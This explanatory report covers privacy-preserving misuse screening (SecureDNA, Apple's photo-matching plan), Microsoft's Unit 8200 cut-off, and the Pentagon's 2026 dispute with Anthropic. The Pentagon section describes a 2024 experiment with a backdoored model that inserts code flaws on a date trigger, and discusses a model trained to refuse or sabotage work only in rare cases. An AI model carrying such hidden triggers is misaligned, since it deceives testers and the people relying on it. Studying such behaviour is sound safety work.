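This works for a parent or a school because the phone's operating system enforces the result. Someone who could replace the operating system would ignore the result. A hidden check can stop a determined attacker only if somebody else receives the result and can refuse the request. For example, SecureDNA screens DNA orders without reading them, and the manufacturer receives the result and can refuse the order.

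## SecureDNA: screening DNA orders without reading them

Companies that make DNA to order want to check whether an order contains part of a dangerous virus or another hazard before they make it. Both the order and the list of dangerous sequences need to stay secret, because an order may reveal a drug the customer has not yet patented, and the list could help someone do harm. SecureDNA, which an international group of biologists and cryptographers launched in late 2022, compares the two without revealing the list to the customer or the order to the organisation that runs the screening. The DNA maker still reads the order because it has to produce the molecule.

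### From an order to an answer

In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) worked out the protocol partly from SecureDNA's source code. The protocol involves the DNA maker, several key servers that each hold a share of one secret key, and a database of hazards in a form that depends on the same key.

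The example below uses small numbers and two key servers. The servers' shares are 1 and 3, which add up to the whole key, 4. After each calculation, we divide the result by 23 and keep only the remainder.

1. The DNA maker's computer cuts the order into short pieces and turns each piece into a number with a public formula. Say one piece becomes 3.
2. The computer disguises the number by raising it to a random power. If the power is 2, it sends 3² = 9 to the key servers.
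3. Each key server raises 9 to the power of its own share. The first returns 9¹ = 9. The second returns 9³ = 729, which leaves 16.
4. The computer multiplies the two replies to get 144, which leaves 6. It then removes the disguise. In this small system, raising a number to the sixth power undoes squaring, and 6⁶ leaves 12.
5. The computer sends 12 to the database, which looks for 12 in its list.

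The final 12 is also what 3⁴ leaves, so the computer has applied the whole key without ever holding it. In general, if *M*(*s*) is the number for piece *s*, *k* the key and *r* the random power,

((*M*(*s*)^*r*)^*k*)^(1/*r*) = *M*(*s*)^*k*.

The key servers cannot tell which piece they are working on, because any other piece, raised to a suitable random power, would also give 9. The database receives 12 but cannot work back to the piece without the key. With realistically large numbers, that would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve in practice.

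This takes much less computation than private information retrieval, because SecureDNA's database can look up one number directly instead of processing every entry. In exchange, the database's operator learns whether there was a match. A given piece of DNA also produces the same number every time, so the operator could notice that two companies had ordered it.

### Who learns what

| Party | What it receives |
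|---|---|
| Customer | Whether the order can go ahead |
| DNA maker | The order and the result |
| Key servers | Disguised pieces, how many there were, when they arrived and the DNA maker's digital credentials |
| Database | Pieces transformed with the key, any matches and the same usage records |
| Curator of the list | The readable list, but no orders |

A match reveals to the DNA maker and the database that part of an order is on the list. The DNA maker then refuses the order and tells the customer. The protocol Sherman and colleagues describe has no step that alerts the police or any other authority.

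The servers collect metadata on usage. They count the sequences that each DNA maker has submitted in the past 24 hours and enforce a limit, so that nobody can reconstruct the list by checking one sequence after another. A large manufacturer combines many customers' orders, so its count reveals little about them. But some laboratories make DNA on site with their own benchtop machine, and a sudden rise in one laboratory's count could suggest that it had started a project.

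Splitting the key protects customers if a hacker takes over one key server. It gives less protection against the SecureDNA Foundation, which generated the key. Anyone with the whole key and the database's records could guess a sequence, transform it and check whether somebody had ordered it. The guess would have to be right, so the risk is small for a new drug and bigger for a well-known gene.

### Permission to order a listed sequence

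Vaccine developers and other approved laboratories sometimes need sequences that are on the list. A biosafety officer can issue them an exemption token, a signed file that names the sequences they may order. The token works only with a one-time code from a small security device, so a stolen copy of the file would not be enough to use the exemption. A laboratory can also issue its staff narrower tokens, limited to sequences named in the original.

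When the laboratory places an order, the DNA maker sends the database the token, the code and the transformed pieces. The database confirms the code and reports which matches the token covers.

The exemption weakens the laboratory's confidentiality. The token lists the permitted sequences and goes to the database, so the database's operator could apparently learn which hazards the laboratory works with, though it cannot read the rest of the order. A defence laboratory with a secret vaccine programme might find this unacceptable. Anthropic's verification scheme for security testers has a similar drawback.

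### Tests and adoption

SecureDNA's developers reported in 2024 that they had tested it on 67 million base pairs, or letters, of DNA made by companies in the United States, Europe and China. Sherman and colleagues describe the screening as almost immediate. They did not review the biology, so their study can't be used to judge how often the system stops harmless orders.

A matching system can have very few accidental alarms because there are so many possible DNA sequences. DNA has four letters, so there are 4³⁰, or about a billion billion, possible pieces of 30 letters. Even if the list had a billion of these pieces, a random piece would match one of them only about once in a billion tries. But real DNA is not random. Harmless organisms share genes with dangerous relatives, so the people who choose the list have to leave out the shared parts.

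SecureDNA is also available in software that scientists use to design DNA. Asimov's *SecureDNA Scanner* describes a version built into the company's Kernel design program that lets scientists check a sequence before sending it to a manufacturer. Manufacturers also have alternatives to SecureDNA. A consortium of them founded in 2009 uses its own common screening protocol.

Governments are starting to require screening, though not necessarily with SecureDNA. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes how screening in the United States moved from voluntary practice to government policy, and covers similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that a US policy of 5 November 2026 requires federally funded researchers to buy from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen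 orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days.

Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of SecureDNA's founders, welcomed the policy but wants it to cover everyone. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* makes the same argument and says that a law to do so has already been drafted. According to 王, the government has given enforcement to its standards agency, NIST, without enough money.

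### The security review

Sherman and colleagues found faults in the protocol around SecureDNA's cryptography, but did not break the cryptography itself. A DNA maker connecting to a key server or the database could confirm which server it had reached, but the server could not be sure who was connecting. In principle, someone who had taken over one server could have posed as a DNA maker and queried the hidden list more often than the limit allowed. A well-known protocol from 1978 had a similar flaw that went unnoticed for 17 years.

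They rated the risk as low, partly because such an attacker could do simpler kinds of damage. SecureDNA fixed the fault in version 1.1.0 with about five lines of code. The review also found that the DNA maker had no independent proof that an answer belonged to its question. This caused no harm under the current settings, and an optional feature of the new version can provide signed proof that an order was screened.

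The reviewers and SecureDNA disagreed about how secret the list needs to be. SecureDNA's team said its secrecy matters less than it seems, because public documents already describe most known hazards, and that the main concern is a few recent discoveries. Sherman and colleagues considered the secrecy important, and pointed out that a much simpler design would be possible if the list didn't have to be secret. They had the impression that SecureDNA cared most about keeping orders secret, because manufacturers might not adopt the system otherwise.

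SecureDNA also relies heavily on monitoring that outsiders cannot inspect. Its team told the reviewers that staff and unpublished software monitor for unusual patterns of queries, and that they can revoke a user's credentials. So a system that hides the content of queries still needs someone to monitor the metadata for misuse. Sherman and colleagues would prefer stronger protocols because careful monitoring is expensive and hard to keep up for years.

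### Apple's plan to match photos

In August 2021, Apple announced a system that would also have compared private items with a hidden list. An iPhone would have checked photos against known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes the steps.

1. The phone computes a fingerprint of the photo called a NeuralHash, which stays the same if someone crops the picture slightly or changes it to black and white.
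2. The phone compares the fingerprint with a scrambled list. The cryptography prevents the phone and its owner from learning the result.
3. The phone uploads the photo with a "safety voucher", which contains the fingerprint and a copy of the image under two layers of encryption.
4. Apple can remove the outer layer only if the photo matched. It can remove the inner layer only when the account has enough matches.
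5. An Apple employee then checks the images, closes the account if they are what the system took them for, and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

The inner layer used secret sharing, which SecureDNA also uses to divide its key. The simplest version hides a number as the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Each share is another point on the line. Two points are enough to draw the line and find the number, but one point reveals nothing about the number, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. More complicated curves need more points.

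Apple's threshold was about 30 matches, according to *Apple letting the content-scanning genie out of the bottle* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021). Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. A threshold can plausibly make the chance that low. If one harmless photo in a million matched by mistake, someone with 100,000 photos would have about a 10% chance of at least one false match, but practically no chance of 30. This assumes that errors are independent, but a parent who takes 40 nearly identical pictures of a baby could get 40 false matches at once. The human review was supposed to catch such cases.

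### The fear of a longer list

Most of the criticism concerned what else the system might search for. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), written by 14 security experts, made the strongest statement. It argued that only policy decisions kept such scanning from spreading to other material that interested governments, and that extending it to text, voice and video would take only a software update. The cryptography hid the photos and the list whatever the list contained. A government could demand that a banned cartoon or a protest poster be added, and the phone's owner would have no way to find out.

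According to Bentham's Gaze, a security research blog, the British government could use the Investigatory Powers Act to order an expansion of the system. Apple would then have to comply or leave the country, and it had declined to say which it would do. In an open letter published by EFF, rights groups also warned that governments would use the system to censor lawful speech.

Matching systems have spread from abuse images to other material. *Outside Looking In* (2022) describes a shared industry list of potential terrorist content, and a Facebook scheme that blocks intimate pictures when the people in them submit copies. These examples make it hard to believe that a list will always keep its original purpose, though adding to a list is not always harmful, since the Facebook scheme helps victims.

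In *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), Apple replied that it would refuse any government's demand to widen the list. It also pointed to safeguards: every entry had to come independently from at least two child-safety organisations in different countries, every phone in the world would hold the same list, and staff would review matches before reporting anyone.

These were real obstacles to one government acting alone or singling out one person, but they would do less against two governments working together or against an image that thousands of dissidents had saved. Human review would stop a report about a protest poster only if Apple remained free to ignore the poster, and whether it would remain free was in dispute.

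Apple delayed the plan after protests and a petition with more than 60,000 signatures, as EFF reports. In December 2022 Apple cancelled it, saying that children could be protected "without companies combing through personal data" (KSL NewsRadio's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos*). When the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, asked Apple to reconsider in August 2023, Apple (2023) replied with arguments close to those its critics had made two years earlier. Apple asked how users could know that a tool for one kind of surveillance had not been changed to look for "political activity or religious persecution", and warned that scanning would give data thieves new openings.

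The decision was bad for abused children, because Apple gave up a detection method it had itself called accurate and private. The Kansas Attorney General has criticised Apple for abandoning the plan. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit over abuse images on iCloud and said that lawmakers should be responsible for protecting children (BNN Bloomberg, *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material*, 2026). West Virginia's separate case is continuing in state court (Douglas, *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court*, 2026).

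SecureDNA's list is hidden too, and somebody could in principle add a rival's valuable gene to see whether anyone orders it. Yet Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, co-wrote both *Bugs in our Pockets* and a paper on SecureDNA. The two positions are compatible because SecureDNA checks what people ask a company to make, while Apple would have checked private photos on people's own phones. SecureDNA's matches are also harder to hide, because a customer whose harmless order keeps failing will complain, whereas an iPhone owner would never have known about a match.

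AI monitoring could use the same safeguard. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the customer sees every alert, so a ministry could object if the software began flagging discussions of sanctions. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) goes further, proposing private matching against lists that outsiders can audit.

### Matching a conversation

A chat is much harder to screen than a DNA order because no list of harmful conversations exists. SecureDNA checks whether a piece of DNA is on a list. With text, small changes in wording defeat exact matching. A ten-word question with three choices for each word can be written in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways, each with a different fingerprint.

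A provider could match meanings instead of exact words, much as NeuralHash matches pictures that look alike. But people with opposite intentions can ask questions with the same meaning, as a bank's security tester and an attacker often do. DNA orders have some of this problem too, which is why SecureDNA needs exemptions. Those exemptions can list exact sequences, though, while a security tester's permit would have to describe whole kinds of conversation.

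Abelson and colleagues say that machine learning is usually the best way to filter text. A trained model can recognise harmful material that nobody has seen before, but it makes mistakes, and what it will flag is harder to specify than the contents of a list. The model also has to process the text itself, so SecureDNA's method of comparing two transformed numbers would not work. To keep the text private, a provider would need to run the model on protected hardware or compute on encrypted text, which is very slow.

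Lists can still cover parts of a conversation. Companies already use them to find abuse images, and could also use them to find known malicious files and stolen passwords. An AI agent that designs DNA could check each sequence with SecureDNA before giving the design to a user. SecureDNA would not see the rest of the conversation, and the check would not depend on whether the agent understood the user's purpose.

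Another advantage of DNA screening is that it happens at the point where a plan becomes physical. Whatever someone learns from a chatbot, a manufacturer can still refuse to make the DNA. This makes it less critical for the AI provider to catch misuse, though Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told Science, as 王 reports, that screening is only one of many measures and that governments should also spend more on vaccines and hospitals. Cyberattacks have no equivalent manufacturer. An attacker can often run the code a model writes straight away, so a provider that wants to prevent the attack has to notice it during the conversation.

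Apple's threshold may be more useful for chats than its list. In the earlier example, a customer that sent 10,000 harmless requests had a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. If the provider could open an alert only after five flags, the chance of opening one by mistake would be about 0.4%. The improvement would be much smaller for a bank's security team, whose false alarms tend to come in clusters. The provider would also learn nothing from the first four flags, which is tolerable for spam but not for a request to help make a pathogen. For biological weapons, it would probably have to set the threshold at one and accept more false alarms.

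## Microsoft and the Israeli military: acting on misuse without opening customer data

SecureDNA and Apple's photo plan both look for misuse by comparing content with a list. In 2025, Microsoft had to decide without looking at any content whether the Israeli military was misusing Azure, its cloud service. Journalists had reported that Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls there. Microsoft had promised its customers not to open their files in such cases, so it searched its own records instead. It found enough evidence to switch off some services, but only after the journalists had described what to look for.

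### What the journalists reported

The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and a Hebrew-language partner published their investigation on 6 August 2025. +972's article, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and engineers from both sides then built a separate area of Azure for the unit. Until then the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. On Azure it began storing the calls of millions of people, and sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

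The leaked documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025. The reporters compared this to 200 million hours of audio, which illustrates the scale but isn't a count of calls. The comparison works out to about 58 megabytes per hour, roughly twice what standard digital telephone audio needs. The reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

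Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft replied that it had worked with Unit 8200 on cybersecurity and had never known of any surveillance of civilians. It said Nadella attended the meeting for only ten minutes. One intelligence source thought managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary must have guessed, because the unit had told them it was out of server space and that the files were audio.

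### Why the first review found nothing

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that internal Microsoft data tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, and that the Israeli military used Azure to compile intercepted calls and messages (SecurityWeek, *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*). In May, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of its first investigation, which combined an internal review with further fact-finding by an outside firm. Microsoft and the firm interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. Microsoft did not name the firm or release its report, according to Fortune.

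Microsoft acknowledged that it can't see how customers use its software on their own machines or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds. Neither limit explains why the review missed an archive on Azure, Microsoft's own cloud.

The closest Microsoft has come to an explanation is to say that The Guardian's allegations were more precise. The review's question may also have been too narrow, since investigators checking whether a cloud service has harmed people could easily overlook a large store of data. Relying on interviews was probably a weakness too, because investigators who won't read the files depend heavily on what employees are willing to say. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that Microsoft later investigated a claim that its Israeli managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used its systems.

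### What Microsoft examined the second time

On 15 August 2025, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate The Guardian's report. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees about the first results on 25 September. Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* set out two principles: Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and it does not access customers' content "in this type of investigation".

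The investigators therefore used financial statements, internal documents, emails and other messages. They found evidence that supported "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

Storage figures show how much data a customer keeps and where. The use of AI services can suggest what the customer does with that data. For example, heavy use of translation would fit an archive of intercepted calls. Staff emails may record what the customer said it wanted. But none of these records establishes whose voices are in the files, and a large archive and heavy use of translation could also fit a collection of captured documents or foreign broadcasts.

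The method suited this allegation better than it would suit most. Mass surveillance is defined largely by its scale, which shows up in storage figures. A single recording would reveal less, because it might come from a lawful wiretap on one suspect. Usage records would be nearly useless for detecting someone who asks a model for help with a pathogen, since the whole conversation might take up less space than a photograph.

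Microsoft did not open the files because it had promised its customers privacy. Smith wrote that The Guardian's sources had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft has not disclosed whether it could technically have opened the files. The phrase "this type of investigation" also leaves room for exceptions, and Microsoft already reviews some flagged AI prompts. A cautious customer would want either a contract that lists the exceptions or encryption keys that Microsoft cannot use.

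### What Microsoft switched off

Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not name the unit that lost them, but The Guardian identified it as Unit 8200. The ministry kept its other Microsoft software, professional services, cloud services and AI services, including translation, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026). Microsoft also continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

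The military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the surveillance from moving to one of them. Without reading content, Microsoft would have to detect such a move by noticing a similar pattern of storage and translation in another subscription. The military could make that harder by dividing the archive among several subscriptions, as an attacker can divide suspicious questions among several accounts.

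Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. Microsoft didn't mention in its summary whether the ministry took that chance. An innocent intelligence unit might have had to reveal a secret to keep the service, and a defence ministry appealing against an AI provider's false alarm could face the same problem.

Microsoft cut off access seven weeks after the article, which was long enough to move the data. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* repeats The Guardian's report that up to 8,000 terabytes left the Netherlands soon after publication, possibly for Amazon's cloud. Fabian's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* cites military officials saying that Unit 8200 had backed everything up and lost no information. An Israeli security official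 told the Associated Press that the decision did "no damage" to the military's operational capabilities. If these accounts are right, Microsoft ended its part in the surveillance without stopping it.

### What Microsoft and Israel have confirmed

Many accounts go further than Microsoft did in Smith's message. The Associated Press, for example, reported that the review had "determined" that the military was using Microsoft's products to help carry out mass surveillance. According to a Guardian report cited by Fabian, Microsoft did tell Israeli officials privately that Unit 8200 had violated the company's terms by storing surveillance data.

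| Allegation | Microsoft's public position | Israeli position |
|---|---|---|
| The military kept data on Azure in the Netherlands | Confirms that the ministry used storage there | The military denies that Microsoft worked with it on storing data |
| The military used Microsoft's AI services | Confirms it | The military denies that Microsoft worked with it on processing data |
| The files were recordings of civilians' calls | Says it had no information about the kind of data | Not addressed directly; the military says it follows international law |
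| Nadella supported the surveillance project | Denies it | Sariel declined to comment |
| The military used the calls to plan airstrikes | Found no evidence of harm in the first review and has published no later finding | Not addressed directly |

The military's denial is hard to reconcile with the officials' claim that Unit 8200 had backed up its data before losing access. The denial may depend on the words "working with", since a customer can rent storage without the seller's engineers helping to fill it. JURIST's *Human rights groups tell Microsoft to suspend business with Israel government* reports Microsoft's statement that it had "no information" about the kind of data. That statement is consistent with Microsoft not opening the files, but harder to reconcile with the source's claim that the unit had told Microsoft they were audio.

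### Employees, rights groups and investors

Some Microsoft employees had been protesting for more than a year. Their group, No Azure for Apartheid, wants Microsoft to end its contracts with the Israeli military. Protesters occupied Smith's office in late August 2025, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). Hossam Nasr, an organiser whom Microsoft had fired, called the September decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but complained that it affected only a few services to one unit. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reports that the organisers were still demanding an end to the contracts a year after their encampment at Microsoft's headquarters.

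Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the cut-off and asked Microsoft to investigate all its Israeli contracts, not only the one journalists had exposed. In May 2026, EFF joined Amnesty and other groups in asking Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings.

Investors objected on a more basic point: Microsoft's checks had failed, and the press had uncovered the misuse instead. In Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), they ask for a report on how well Microsoft detects customers' misuse of its cloud and AI. They count at least 635 active subscriptions with the Israeli military. They also argue that because Microsoft fired four employees who protested, others may be discouraged from reporting abuses. A similar proposal won 26.34% of the vote in 2025, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. Shareholders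 were due to vote on the new one on 8 December 2026.

The dismissals could make misuse harder to detect. If Microsoft won't read customers' files, its employees are among the few people who can report misuse to it, and they may keep quiet if they expect to be fired for it.

### What changed in 2026

In May 2026, Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli subsidiary, was "stepping down". Its statement praised the subsidiary's growth (The National, 2026). Globes linked his departure to the investigation into how open the subsidiary's managers had been. It also reported that several managers in the subsidiary's governance department had left and that Microsoft France had taken temporary charge. Microsoft declined to comment on that report, so the reasons for his departure remain unconfirmed. No Azure for Apartheid accused Microsoft of trying to cover up its own actions.

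Microsoft reported in its June summary that Covington had finished its work and that the factual findings were unchanged. The summary does not mention Haimovich. The investors criticise the summary for leaving out detailed findings, including whether the military used the data to choose targets. However, investigators who never opened the files might not have been able to determine that.

Microsoft also described five changes, mostly aimed at learning about a customer's plans without reading its data:

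- stronger reviews before it signs contracts related to national security
- a closer look at how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States
- periodic reviews of its policies as projects and political circumstances change
- more guidance for employees on acceptable use and when to raise questions
- a channel through which employees can report concerns, anonymously if they wish

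The clearances may matter most, because an employee with a foreign security clearance might know exactly what a military customer is doing but be forbidden to tell headquarters. The reporting channel would not solve that, because revealing a state secret is illegal even when done anonymously.

None of the five changes adds an automatic check for suspicious usage. Microsoft could add one, for example to alert a review team whenever an intelligence agency's use of storage and translation both grow sharply. It might have caught this case earlier, but it would probably raise many false alarms, because agencies have many lawful reasons to store and translate more, especially in a war.

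### What the records reveal about a military customer

As far as anyone has shown, Microsoft kept its promise not to read the files. But Unit 8200 still lost much of its secrecy because its dealings with Microsoft left separate records. According to +972 Magazine, the leaked documents showed that the unit intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including top secret material, and hoped to increase the amount tenfold within a few years. Nobody had to open a recording to learn these plans. An AI customer's emails with a provider's sales team could also reveal its plans, and zero data retention wouldn't prevent this because it covers only prompts and responses.

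Technical logs can also reveal sensitive information. On 7 December 2026, two rights groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work or medical care. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that the groups cite leaked logs, which they say show that Microsoft's Dutch servers handle the app's monitoring, security and authentication. Amnesty's Security Lab reviewed the logs, but the regulator has not ruled on the complaint. If the groups are right, the logs reveal which military system was running on which servers.

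Usage records can therefore expose both misuse and a military's lawful secrets. A sudden rise in translation from one language could mean that an army is preparing an operation. Microsoft needs some of these figures for billing, so it could not stop keeping them altogether. It could limit who sees them, keep less detail and delete them sooner, but investigators would then have less evidence.

In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Microsoft later acted without such an order.

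Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, sees some value in that power. Courts tend to defer to governments on national security, and agencies under pressure to prevent the next attack may not restrain themselves, so a cloud company may be one of the few effective checks on surveillance. But nobody elected Microsoft, and Berger asks where its responsibility would end, since intelligence agencies also use Word and Windows. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raises a similar question about AI models. Berger calls for clear policies in advance and warns that security agencies may stop relying on private companies, especially foreign ones, if such cut-offs become common.

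Israel seems to be moving partly in that direction. Globes reports estimates that defence computing units have shifted a significant part of their cloud infrastructure from Microsoft to Amazon and Google. Those companies agreed to build data centres in Israel and are believed to have accepted terms that make it hard for them to cancel. The ministry's contract with Microsoft is up for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale.

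## Classified and on-premise models: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Microsoft could cut off part of Unit 8200's service because it ran the servers. A government can avoid that risk, and keep its questions from the provider, by running a model where the provider can't reach it. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, already used Anthropic's Claude this way. In 2026 it nevertheless concluded that Anthropic had too much influence over military operations and banned Claude from its systems.

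### Ways to keep the questions inside government

The provider can run its own service on a classified cloud, a set of data centres reserved for secret government work. OpenAI said its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon works this way. Requests stay on approved machines, but OpenAI operates the software around the model, so it can check the requests and change its filters.

A provider can also give customers a copy of the model to run on air-gapped machines, which have no link to outside networks. Google offers its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, equipment that customers can install in their own buildings and run without any connection to Google.

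A government that wants no supplier can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, and it runs on a single high-end AI chip. OpenAI cannot tell whether a ministry is using it. Developers also struggle to enforce these models' licences. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military described an intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama, whose licence banned military use.

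Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security work, had features of the first two arrangements. Anthropic supplied only the model, which ran on the platforms of partners such as the software company Palantir.

| Arrangement | Who can monitor use | Who controls updates | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's service on a classified cloud | OpenAI, by its own account, and the government | OpenAI | OpenAI or the government |
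| Claude Gov on partners' platforms | The government and its contractors | Anthropic trains new versions, and the Pentagon decides whether to install them | The government and its contractors |
| Gemini on air-gapped machines | Whoever operates the machines | Google supplies new versions, and the operator installs them | The operator |
| gpt-oss-120b on a ministry's own hardware | The ministry | The ministry | The ministry |

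### What each side wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million while those bans applied.

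The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the bans in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Anthropic thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. It also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The law already allows the military to buy and analyse commercial data about Americans, including location records, so a promise to obey the law would not have ruled out the surveillance Anthropic feared.

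The Pentagon didn't want a supplier to impose limits that Congress had not. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either ban. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack would probably see it as a veto. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

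Michael also worried about the Pentagon's dependence on Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised for classified settings, and Michael said discovering this dependence was a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders. Jeans and Stone of Reuters reported that Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used prompts and workflows that engineers had built with Claude Code.

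On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

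Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government later conceded that no law authorised such a broad ban on contractors. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for non-military work, and that they could even use it under a general licence to write software for military systems unless the Pentagon told them not to.

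Negotiations continued regardless. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts to Claude or directly see how the military used the model. Claude Gov included a safeguard that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the safeguard could not block anything. The two bans were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

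In a Pentagon memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden back doors. The government gave the court no technical explanation of how Anthropic could do this. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model stays fixed and that the company cannot alter it or shut it down. By August the government had largely backed away from Michael's claim.

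The Pentagon had a better argument about the next version. Anthropic could in principle train a new model to refuse military work or do it badly. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every version before installing it, so they would probably notice if Claude started refusing ordinary tasks, but they might miss a change that appeared only in rare circumstances. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior.

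But any developer could hide something similar. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only difference was the government's distrust of Anthropic.

### The question about the Maduro raid

Part of that distrust came from a question an Anthropic executive reportedly asked. US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, on 3 January 2026. In February a senior official claimed that the executive had contacted Palantir to ask whether the military had used Claude in the raid, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company had discussed particular operations with the Pentagon or raised concerns with partners beyond routine technical matters. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations".

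In his memo, Michael treated the question as a warning. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his view that the question "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested to the appeals court that there had been a misunderstanding. But according to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had told Palantir of its concerns about how Claude was used in the raid.

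The California court could not tell from the government's record whether the executive's concern was technical, legal or moral. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use in question. Amodei had also told the Pentagon, before it acted, that Anthropic had no objection.

The public evidence doesn't settle what the executive said. If the executive asked whether Claude had been used, that would fit Anthropic's claim that it couldn't see the prompts, since a company that could read them would have had less need to ask. It would also show that a supplier without technical access can still learn about secret operations through its business contacts. The Pentagon had some reason to object to that. But other suppliers will have noticed what happened to Anthropic and may avoid asking about uses that worry them.

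### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in California on 27 August. The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

| | California, August | Washington, September |
|---|---|---|
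| Law | Section 3252, enacted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
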